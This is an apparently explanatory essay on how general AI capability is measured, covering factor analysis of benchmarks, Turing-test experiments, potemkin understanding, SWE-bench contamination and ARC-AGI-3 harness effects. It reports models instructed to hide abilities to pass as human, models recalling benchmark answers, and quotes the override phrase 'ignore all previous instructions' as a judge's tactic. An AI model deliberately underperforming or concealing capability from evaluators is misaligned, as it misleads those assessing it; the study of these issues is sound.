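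The conclusion still holds, and a more realistic example supports it better. Suppose an agent can do 96 of 100 varied office tasks, and δ is 0.05. The agent has breadth if every task is equally likely, but not in an office where the four tasks it can't do make up a fifth of the work. This is unsurprising, since a student can likewise pass an exam on one half of the syllabus and fail one on the other half.

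Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality. His proof covers only changes larger than δ, and smaller ones are often harmless. An agent that fails 1% of the time, when 5% is allowed, stays general until at least four percentage points of probability move to tasks it cannot do. Only an agent already at the limit can lose its generality through an arbitrarily small change.

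His theorem on robustness makes a plainer mistake by ignoring that the robustness condition allows some failures. He claims that an agent fails the condition if some change to the tasks lowers its performance on any positive share of them. But if the change does harm on 1% of tasks and the tolerance is 5%, the agent is robust on the other 99% and passes. The last step of the proof is valid only if the tolerance is zero.

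The claim Majumdar presents as most decisive is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, from the code of an arbitrary program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. An arbitrary program may run forever, so a checker could wait indefinitely for an answer, but Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. If the tasks are finite in number and an examiner can simulate them, she can run the agent on each one until it finishes or uses up its budget, then add up the scores. With infinitely many tasks, an exact verdict may be impossible in some cases, but the theorem as he applies it doesn't establish this for agents with limited budgets.

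He also argues that no finite record of results can settle the question for every possible distribution. In his construction, a task the agent always fails has some probability of coming up on each draw. If that probability is 10%, an examiner who draws 100 tasks has a 99.997% chance of seeing it at least once. Tests need an enormous sample to distinguish an agent that fails 4.99% of the time from one that fails 5.01%, but that is true of any measurement near a threshold.

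The demand to specify the tasks, the standard of success and the budget survives, but Majumdar goes too far in inferring that a claim of AGI without them is undefined and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors. "Tall" is relative to a group, but people understand "she is tall" because the context makes the group clear, and no one thinks predicting that a child will be tall is a category error. Similarly, most people who talk about AGI have in mind roughly the mental work that humans do. A system that did nearly all of that work well would pass under any sensible weighting of the tasks. The choice of tasks matters most when a system does some kinds of work brilliantly and others badly, as GPT-5 did on the battery.

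### One factor behind many scores

Generality might turn out to be a property of the systems and not of the list of tasks. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, g, contributes to all of them. Legg and Hutter note that some psychologists define intelligence as g. If a single factor also contributed to all of AI models' scores, researchers could discover general intelligence in the data without choosing what it should contain.

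Several researchers have looked for a general factor in language models using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding how few underlying numbers per model would reproduce the pattern of its scores. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation. This factor correlated only moderately with model size (0.49). In 2024, Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac again found a general factor, among 591 models and 12 tests, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflected intelligence or merely achievement, meaning what the models had already learned. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models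 on 27 tasks and instead found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that test scores can be correlated even if there is no general ability. Suppose that a mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and that each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. Factor analysis will then produce a strong general factor, even though it comes only from the overlap between the tests.

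Scores on different tests can also rise together across models because developers spent far more on some models than on others. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points to a history quiz and ten points to an algebra test, the two scores will rise together across a leaderboard, even if nothing inside any model connects history with algebra. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. A fairer study would compare models trained with similar amounts of compute and data and see how much of the factor remained.

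The choice of tests matters just as much. Leaderboards consist largely of short written questions that a computer can mark, and researchers drop questions that all models get right or all get wrong, because these don't separate the models. Chollet makes the same point about people using physical fitness. Running, swimming and basketball scores would all correlate, and a statistician could extract a general fitness factor, but it would not measure how humans would fare on Venus. If half the tests on a leaderboard involved folding laundry or remembering a client's wishes from a month ago, the general factor in the models' scores might shrink or split.

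Even a well-established general factor would describe how systems differ, not what any one of them has. A thousand identical copies of a brilliant scientist would all get the same scores, so there would be no variation to analyse and no factor, yet each copy would be as intelligent as the original. Similarly, a model can rank first on a leaderboard's general factor when every model on the leaderboard is poor. Someone would still have to decide what score counts as general intelligence.

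The factor could still turn out to be more than an effect of the tests. Researchers could calculate it from today's benchmarks and use it to predict how models will rank on tests that other people write later, with unfamiliar formats and subjects. If the predictions kept succeeding among models of similar size and training, the best explanation would be that the models differ in some ability that carries over to new tasks. People came to trust thermometers in a similar way, because the thermometers agreed in cases that nobody had used to build them. The more the new tests differed from the old ones, the wider the range of tasks to which researchers could say the ability applies.

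## Experiments in which people try to tell machines from humans

Unlike tests made up of many tasks, Turing's imitation game rewards a machine for seeming like a person, and language models are the first machines with a serious chance of winning. Jones and Bergen (2026) report the best-known experiment, which they first made public in 2025, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

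The researchers recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, knowing that one was a machine. After five minutes, or sooner if she liked, she said which was human, how sure she was and why. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. The median conversation had only eight messages, so a judge typically sent about four to the person and four to the machine.

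The machines tested were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from the 1960s. With plain instructions, the researchers told a language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it the rules and some recent news. With persona instructions, they added that it should write like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

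The table gives each system's pass rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| System | Instructions | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
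| GPT-4o | Plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who guessed would mistake the machine for the human half the time, so Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%. With the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama passed in both groups. With plain instructions, they failed among the students but passed among the Prolific workers, partly because the samples were small. GPT-4.5's 42% comes from 76 games, so chance could shift it by about 11 points either way. This standard gets easier to meet as the number of games falls. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check that the judges could recognise a weak machine, since ELIZA would have won about half its games if the judges had all been guessing.

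### One model, two pass rates

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with plain instructions and 73% when told to adopt a persona. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so it could do the same sums and write the same programs. If the pass rate measured general capability, the two figures should have been about equal.

Instructions also change exam scores. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may get it right when asked to work step by step, but this doesn't mean that maths exams measure nothing. The better instructions bring out more of the ability being tested, so an examiner can treat the best score as the estimate of that ability. The persona instead brought out slang and shyness, which are not what a test of general intelligence is meant to measure.

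Perhaps the plain instructions exposed an inability to work out what would seem human. Bergen suggested something like this to the news site PsyPost, saying that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to figure out what that takes (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). This would be a real but narrow limitation, and a newer model may not have it. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a description of their experiment and had it write its own instructions for playing a human. Their judges then did no better than chance.

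Comparisons between systems also show that a pass rate depends on the machine, its instructions, the human rival and the judge together. GPT-4o can write working programs and summarise a contract, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's own words into questions, yet GPT-4o's pass rate was 21% and ELIZA's was 23%. The human players' results also varied with the system they faced. People from the same two groups beat ELIZA in 77% of games but GPT-4.5 with the persona in only 27%, though they were no less intelligent when they played GPT-4.5.

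### How a machine can beat the person

A machine can seem more human to a judge than a person does, because the judge cannot see directly which is which. She compares each player with her ideas of how people and machines write, and either idea can be wrong. People who are curt, formal or unusually well informed are a poor match for her idea of how people write.

Suppose judges rate how human each player seems from 1 to 10, and real people are spread evenly over the ten scores. A machine that always gets an 8 beats the 70% of people who score from 1 to 7 and wins half its games against the 10% who also get an 8. Its pass rate is 75%, close to GPT-4.5's, because it is reliably convincing and many of the people it competes against are not.

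The human players also had no coaching, whereas GPT-4.5 had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the humans would have done as well as GPT-4.5 with the same instructions.

A machine that judges take for the human 73% of the time is not, strictly speaking, indistinguishable from a person, since the judges would be right that often if they reversed their verdicts. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a pass rate above 50% shows that the experimenters made a mistake. That doesn't follow, because judges can share a false belief about how machines write, and a well-run experiment will reveal that belief. Jones and Bergen point out that two real people would not each be chosen half the time either, since one will usually seem more human than the other.

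### What the judges asked and noticed

In 61% of games judges made small talk, for instance about the player's day or job. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked whether the player was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, although Turing's examples were about arithmetic, chess and poetry.

Judges often asked about the weather or human experiences, but these questions were among the least effective, perhaps because human writing so often describes both. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better at the task anyway.

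When judges explained their verdicts, they mentioned writing style most often (27%), followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Some said they could just tell. Their verdicts were most accurate when they noticed how a player dealt with questions, or that a player didn't know something any AI should know, which suggested the player was human.

In the Finnish experiment, wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points across the 58 rounds in which judges relied mainly on language. One judge based her choice on a missing comma and a colloquial form like "gonna". Segersven and Henttonen had expected their judges to do well, because everyday Finnish, which models have seen less of, differs a great deal from written Finnish. When judges instead used what they knew about the strengths and weaknesses of language models, right answers led by 29 points.

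An old worry about human judges is that they readily attribute understanding to very simple programs, as Weizenbaum's secretary seemed to. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect. ELIZA's 23% pass rate may partly reflect this effect and partly reflect careless judging. If 46% of judges had tossed a coin and the rest had always recognised ELIZA, its pass rate would also have been 23%. Rahimov and colleagues suspect the study's design for this reason, and note that Jones and Bergen offered no bonus for a correct answer and did not check that participants had understood the rules.

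Many of the judges who chose ELIZA gave a different kind of reason. One said the player was sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. They had learned from modern chatbots that machines are polite and helpful, and ELIZA is neither. These judges chose the program because it seemed unlike their idea of a clever machine, which is almost the opposite of the ELIZA effect as people usually describe it.

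### Longer games and better judges

Because five-minute games are short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and games that always lasted 15 minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. Llama had won 65% among Prolific workers in the shorter games. The extra ten minutes may have helped the judges a little, but with about 150 games in each condition, the nine-point drop could also be chance.

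Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, a study at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They set no time limit, put the players in separate rooms and tested GPT-4-Turbo, which the judges identified in 36 of 37 games. To follow Turing closely, they also ran his party game with a man and a woman, in which the judges were right in only 16 of 37 games (43%). The machine therefore failed badly by Turing's own standard. The party game result also suggests that the usual benchmark of 50% is close to the one Turing had in mind.

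Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed in other experiments. Their judges took 14 minutes on average to identify the machine, but were not significantly more accurate in longer games. This is weak evidence either way, because a judge who spots the machine at once ends the game early. The 15-minute repeat is more informative because the experimenters fixed the length. Two models still passed in it.

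The instructions are at least as likely an explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language and to answer in no more than two sentences, though they also told it to make grammatical mistakes. Jones and Bergen's successful persona used slang. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so its failure is weak evidence about them. Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that their result may extend to other language models therefore looks doubtful.

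The Finnish games, which Segersven and Henttonen ran in May 2026, lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Everyone played judge and respondent at once, and the average judge asked only about five questions, so the games tested judges less thoroughly than their length suggests. In the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With only 33 firm verdicts, chance could shift the share of correct ones by about 17 points, so the judges may have had some ability to tell machines from humans that the experiment was too small to detect.

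Other changes to the test can make a machine easier to identify. Rahimov and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, a human persona. In a two-minute chat with a single partner, 44% of judges recognised it as a machine. In a five-minute game that added a human player, a quiz on the rules and a bonus for success, 71% did. Without the persona, the figures were 68% and 93%. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results don't show which changes helped. The percentages are also hard to compare, because the partner in the short chat was always a machine, so a judge who called everyone a machine would have scored 100%. In the longer game, judges had to choose between two players.

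The length of a conversation alone may matter less than expected. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read group discussions from social media beside imitations written by a model, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to tell apart. But the participants could only read the discussions, and extra time should matter most when people can use it to ask better questions.

There is little evidence about expert judges. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were not consistently better at spotting them. Temtsin and colleagues excluded students and staff of computer science and philosophy because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. Segersven and Henttonen describe the closest thing to a test with experts, which took place among rock climbers. The model's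 answers got the facts and slang of climbing right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes holding a first round to find the people best at catching machines, then testing the machines against them.

Rahimov and colleagues would also let judges use the internet and other AI systems, though they did not try it. An AI assistant might not have helped much. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models judged recordings of spoken conversations and were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. The best model was right 63% of the time, and several called almost everything human.

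No published experiment appears to have had judges with a proven record of catching machines question a current model for hours, or to have given the judges tools. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts, to future work. So current evidence supports only the claim that several language models, given suitable instructions, can pass for human when ordinary judges ask them a handful of questions.

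### Why a more capable machine has to hide it

Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. A person who types 40 words a minute needs about a minute and a half to write a message that long, but a language model can do it in a few seconds, so their software delayed each of the model's replies according to the length of the messages. Without the delay, the judges could have identified the model by its speed, which is an advantage in almost any job.

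Broad knowledge can also reveal that a model is a machine. Few people can explain a tax rule, correct a sentence in Portuguese and name the side effects of a drug within five minutes, so a model that can do all three must claim ignorance of at least two to pass as human. Temtsin and colleagues point out that in an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which the judge talked to only one partner, GPT-4's instructions described it as not very knowledgeable and "pretty bad at math". They compare this with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that its developers presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, a persona that may have made judges more forgiving of its mistakes.

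A machine needs some skill to conceal its abilities, since it has to know what people usually don't know. But a judge who reads "no idea, sorry" cannot tell whether the machine is withholding an answer or doesn't have one. A machine that could do the work of a hundred specialists might send the same message as one that could barely hold a conversation.

Jones and Bergen argue that a model cannot pass the test with simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than about half the real people it is compared with. This is persuasive if judges consider many different qualities. But if they choose mostly on style, as many of these judges did, a model could pass just by writing in a style that ordinary people happen not to use in an experiment.

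### What a long test with a skilled judge could show

Most of these weaknesses come from short games and casual questions, so defenders of the test want longer games and more probing questions. Ordinary benchmarks use fixed questions, which may have appeared in a model's training data. A judge can make up new questions, follow up on the answers, and test almost any ability that people can show in writing. For example, she can invent a card game, explain the rules, play a few hands and then change one rule. She can paste in a faulty program, ask for a correction, and ask what would happen if the input were empty. She can also teach the machine twenty words of an invented language and test it on them two hours later.

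Rahimov and colleagues conclude that a machine that stayed indistinguishable from a human through long, varied and complex interactions would have shown human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world. They suggest making the human player an expert, such as a professional programmer, so the machine has to match expert work. Some forecasting questions about AGI also require a long Turing test. Passing one would be far better evidence than any experimental result so far, because the machine would need most of the abilities the judge tested.

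Even so, a judge cannot tell from a typed conversation whether a machine can cook a meal or notice that a patient looks unwell. A day of questions is also too short to show whether it would learn a job over six months or still be reliable at the ten-thousandth invoice. The judge may miss mistakes in fields she doesn't know. And because the machine must not outdo people too obviously if it is to pass, the test cannot measure how far its abilities exceed theirs.

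Failure would also remain hard to interpret, as French argued. Segersven and Henttonen cite earlier games in which people tried to pass as members of other social groups. Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, though they obviously didn't lack general intelligence.

In a long test, the judge's questions provide nearly all the evidence of ability. If she teaches the machine a new card game and it masters the game, she learns that it can pick up new rules, whether or not she has guessed that it is a machine. An examiner interested in general capability could keep the questions and drop both the human rival and the guess about who is human.

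## Experiments that test whether a correct answer reflects a general ability

An examiner who asks the judge's questions without trying to identify the human still has to decide what a correct answer shows. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. General capability is a competence, but tests record only performance. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly has the competence but performs badly. A schoolboy who has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408 performs well on that question but may still be unable to multiply.

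Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, describe a benchmark score as the "joint product of capacity and exposure". A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may never have met the material, and nobody thinks an adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject she hasn't studied. Success is ambiguous in the same way. If a model remembers the answers to a share *s* of the questions and gets each of the others right with probability *p*, its expected score is

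s + (1 − s) · p

A model that remembers the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has an even chance of getting each of the rest right will score about 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). Another model that remembers none of the answers but can solve 80% of such problems will get the same score. On a new set of questions, the first model drops to 50% and the second stays at 80%.

Outsiders can't correct for *s*, because companies don't publish their training text. Subasioglu and Subasioglu conclude that the problem affects every assessment based on what a system can currently do. That seems too pessimistic, because if the questions are new, *s* is zero and the score is just *p*. Practice on similar questions may still have raised *p*. This matters to someone who defines intelligence as efficient learning, as Chollet does, but less to someone who only wants to know what the model can do.

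### When to call an answer mimicry

Subasioglu and Subasioglu warn that the common criticism that language models only mimic intelligence can assume what the critic is supposed to prove, because calling a chatbot's reasoning mimicry already implies that there is nothing more behind it. They therefore define the word more narrowly. A system mimics a capacity if it shows the outward signs of that capacity but lacks the mechanism that people ordinarily think the capacity requires. Whether a system is a mimic in this sense depends on how it works, and a mimic may be more useful than a system that has the mechanism.

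This is an improvement, but someone still has to say which mechanism the capacity requires. Most people add long numbers by carrying digits from column to column. A machine that adds 15 to 28 by counting up fifteen steps from 28 doesn't carry digits, but few people would say that it mimics addition, because its method gives the right sum for any two whole numbers, however slowly. A parrot that says "four" whenever it hears "two plus two" has no such method. Addition requires only some procedure that works in general. But people disagree about what understanding a poem requires, so they will also disagree about whether a model mimics it.

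Researchers seldom know how a large model produced an answer, so most of their experiments use a second task that a system with the general ability could do but one relying on a shortcut could not.

### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstands the concept would answer all of them correctly. A model might make mistakes that no person makes, and so could pass the keystone without understanding the concept. They call this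 potemkin understanding.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases, using a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't.

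The table gives the share of wrong answers about concepts that the model had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rates for judging examples, so that guessing gives a rate of 100%. The table shows those rates before doubling.

| Model | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
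| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

These are high rates for models that could nearly always state the definition, but the experiment lacks a human control. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and they support this with examples of mistakes such a person would not make. Many teachers would doubt the assumption, and Mancoridis and colleagues grant that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until he has used it a few times. When they counted only concepts that a model had both defined and applied correctly several times, its later answers improved only modestly. But some of the questions were hard. Behavioural scientists had to decide which psychological biases appeared in posts from a Reddit forum, and testing ordinary people on the same questions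 would have shown how many of the models' errors came from the difficulty of the material.

A second experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. The model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then classifies it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, reasoning models that write out their working before they answer, did so in 2% or less, so severe inconsistency of this kind isn't inherent in language models. But a model can be consistently wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 still made many mistakes when it edited examples.

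The reasoning models did worse in a third experiment. Each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and recognise them as wrong. Averaged over all the models, about 31% of the grades disagreed with whether the model had meant the answer to be right or wrong. For o3-mini the figure was 33%. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers, which the test doesn't count. It is better described as a lower bound on error, because an ambiguous question or a careless slip would also produce a disagreement, and a slip needn't be a misunderstanding, as the tired accountant shows.

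All of these models came out by early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but the reasoning about exams doesn't depend on the date. A person's correct answers are good evidence of her other abilities because we know how human errors cluster, and we can't assume that a model's errors cluster the same way.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Other experiments test whether a model can transfer what it learned from one task to another that depends on the same facts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) takes its example from the history of astronomy. Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions, and Newton later discovered the law of gravity, which explains the ellipses and much else.

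Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters, and its only task was to predict the planets' next positions. It did this almost perfectly even for solar systems it had never met, with an R² above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is exact. The researchers then gave it a little extra training to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law that force is

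F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model saw the correct forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a computer search to find the formula that best fitted the model's predicted forces. The search found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), doesn't include distance. As a control, they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. That search found Newton's law all five times.

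The control shows that the search works, but the simple method had an easier task than the transformer. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so a model given only positions can't distinguish a heavy planet from a light one on the same orbit, although the force on the heavy one is greater. In the larger test, Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model two true forces from each solar system it would be tested on. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass. The model still did badly, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

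They found something similar with the board game Othello. Several networks trained on records of games chose legal moves over 99% of the time. The researchers then trained them further on made-up labels that depended only on the position of the pieces, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to two games that had reached the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, and so did an identical network that had skipped the initial training on Othello games. The trained networks tended to treat different positions alike when those positions allowed the same next moves. A network can choose a legal move by knowing only which moves are allowed, without knowing the whole position.

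Yet learning to predict moves did help with other tasks. When the networks were tested on whether black or white had more pieces on the board, the transformer with Othello training was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without it. The trained transformer had learned something reusable about the board, though not everything a player sees there.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun. Ten of the positions came with the gravitational force, labelled only "outcome", and the model had to fill in the missing outcomes. In the sample prompt, multiplying the outcome by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 at both of the first two known points, so a reader who thought of Newton's law could find every missing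 value by dividing that number by the squared distance. Across five solar systems, most of the models' predictions were poor.

These models were trained on a great deal of text about Newton's law. They may have failed to recognise that it applied here, or recognised it and then made mistakes in hundreds of lines of arithmetic. The test doesn't distinguish between the two. It was also very small, had no human control, and used models from the first half of 2025.

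People can also fail when the form of a problem changes. In a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if one side has this, the other side has that". When the cards show letters and numbers, only about one person in ten chooses correctly. Most people succeed when the rule is about who is old enough to drink alcohol, although the logic is the same. Their ability to reason is real but narrower than the word "logic" suggests. Likewise, a model's failure to transfer what it has learned may show only that its ability is narrow, not that it is mimicking reasoning.

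### What researchers find inside the models

Vafa and colleagues' planetary model may have failed because of how they built it. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, nothing indicated that tokens 3,000 and 3,001 stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which finds the weighted sum of a model's internal numbers that best tracks a known quantity. For position, that sum had an R² of only 0.86, and by this measure the model represented a circular orbit imprecisely. Without an accurate position for a planet, a model can't work out its distance from the sun, which it needs to calculate the force between them.

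Liu and colleagues then trained new models that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise during training, because without it small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. They also varied how many past positions a model received. With 100 positions, a probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (0.9). With only two positions, the probe recovered the force (0.999) better than the ellipse. The same kind of network thus resembled Kepler's approach, based on ellipses, or Newton's, based on forces, depending on how many past positions it received.

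The second result is less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

so a model that sees only two positions and predicts the third accurately has to calculate the acceleration or something equivalent. Every sun in these simulations also had the same mass, so the models never had to learn how mass affects the force. Nor does a probe show that a model uses the information it contains, as Vafa and colleagues had pointed out about earlier studies. But the experiment does show that the first failure came at least partly from particular design choices, and it is weak evidence of any limit on transformers in general.

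It also shows that a model's accuracy can reveal little about its method. The Keplerian models, which saw 100 positions and fitted ellipses, predicted orbits better than the Newtonian models, which computed forces, because fitting ellipses was less sensitive to noise.

Researchers have found reusable mechanisms in language models as well. One of the best understood is the induction head, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, presents as the prototypical circuit. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned a Mr Quibbleworth, the induction head helps the model complete "Mr" the next time, even if that name appears nowhere in its training text. The mechanism is small, but it works for any word, and a lookup table has no equivalent.

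By contrast, Vafa and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers found "bags of heuristics", or collections of separate rules of thumb, in networks that played Othello or did mathematics. Networks evidently contain both general procedures and rules of thumb, so finding an induction head doesn't show how a model answered a question about contract law.

### A coding test that stopped measuring coding

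SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about a year and a half to show how well their models could write software. Each problem comes from a real fault reported in one of twelve open-source projects. The model receives the report and the faulty code and has to repair the code, which hidden tests then check. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026.

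OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this version of the benchmark, which it had created. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one problem required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the fault using any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

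The audited problems were the ones that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, only slightly above the record at the time.

A model can get past that point if it has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled a project's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions in detail. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

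Flawed tests lower a model's score and earlier exposure to the problems raises it, so the net error is hard to estimate. The benchmark lost construct validity mainly because the models improved. When models solved a third of the 500 problems, the 82 bad ones made little difference to their ranking, and a rise from 30% to 50% almost certainly reflected better programming. Once scores were near the top, much of the remaining difference between models came from the bad problems, which a model was most likely to pass if it remembered the answers.

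OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and now estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken.

### Unfamiliar games and the memory to learn them

A test can keep out memorised answers by using newly invented problems. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need, so a player who eventually succeeds by acting at random still scores poorly.

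ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another on games that the organisation keeps off its public site. The set-ups differed in the harness, the software that passes each state of the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept the hidden reasoning behind Astra's earlier moves and condensed the record when it grew too long.

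| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well however much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Standard harness, it generally did better when it could reason more, though for some reason it did worst at the low setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model therefore had to work the game out again on each turn with only a record of its moves and some brief notes, and the oldest moves disappeared as the record grew. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% under these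 conditions and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize itself reported the large gap for Astra.

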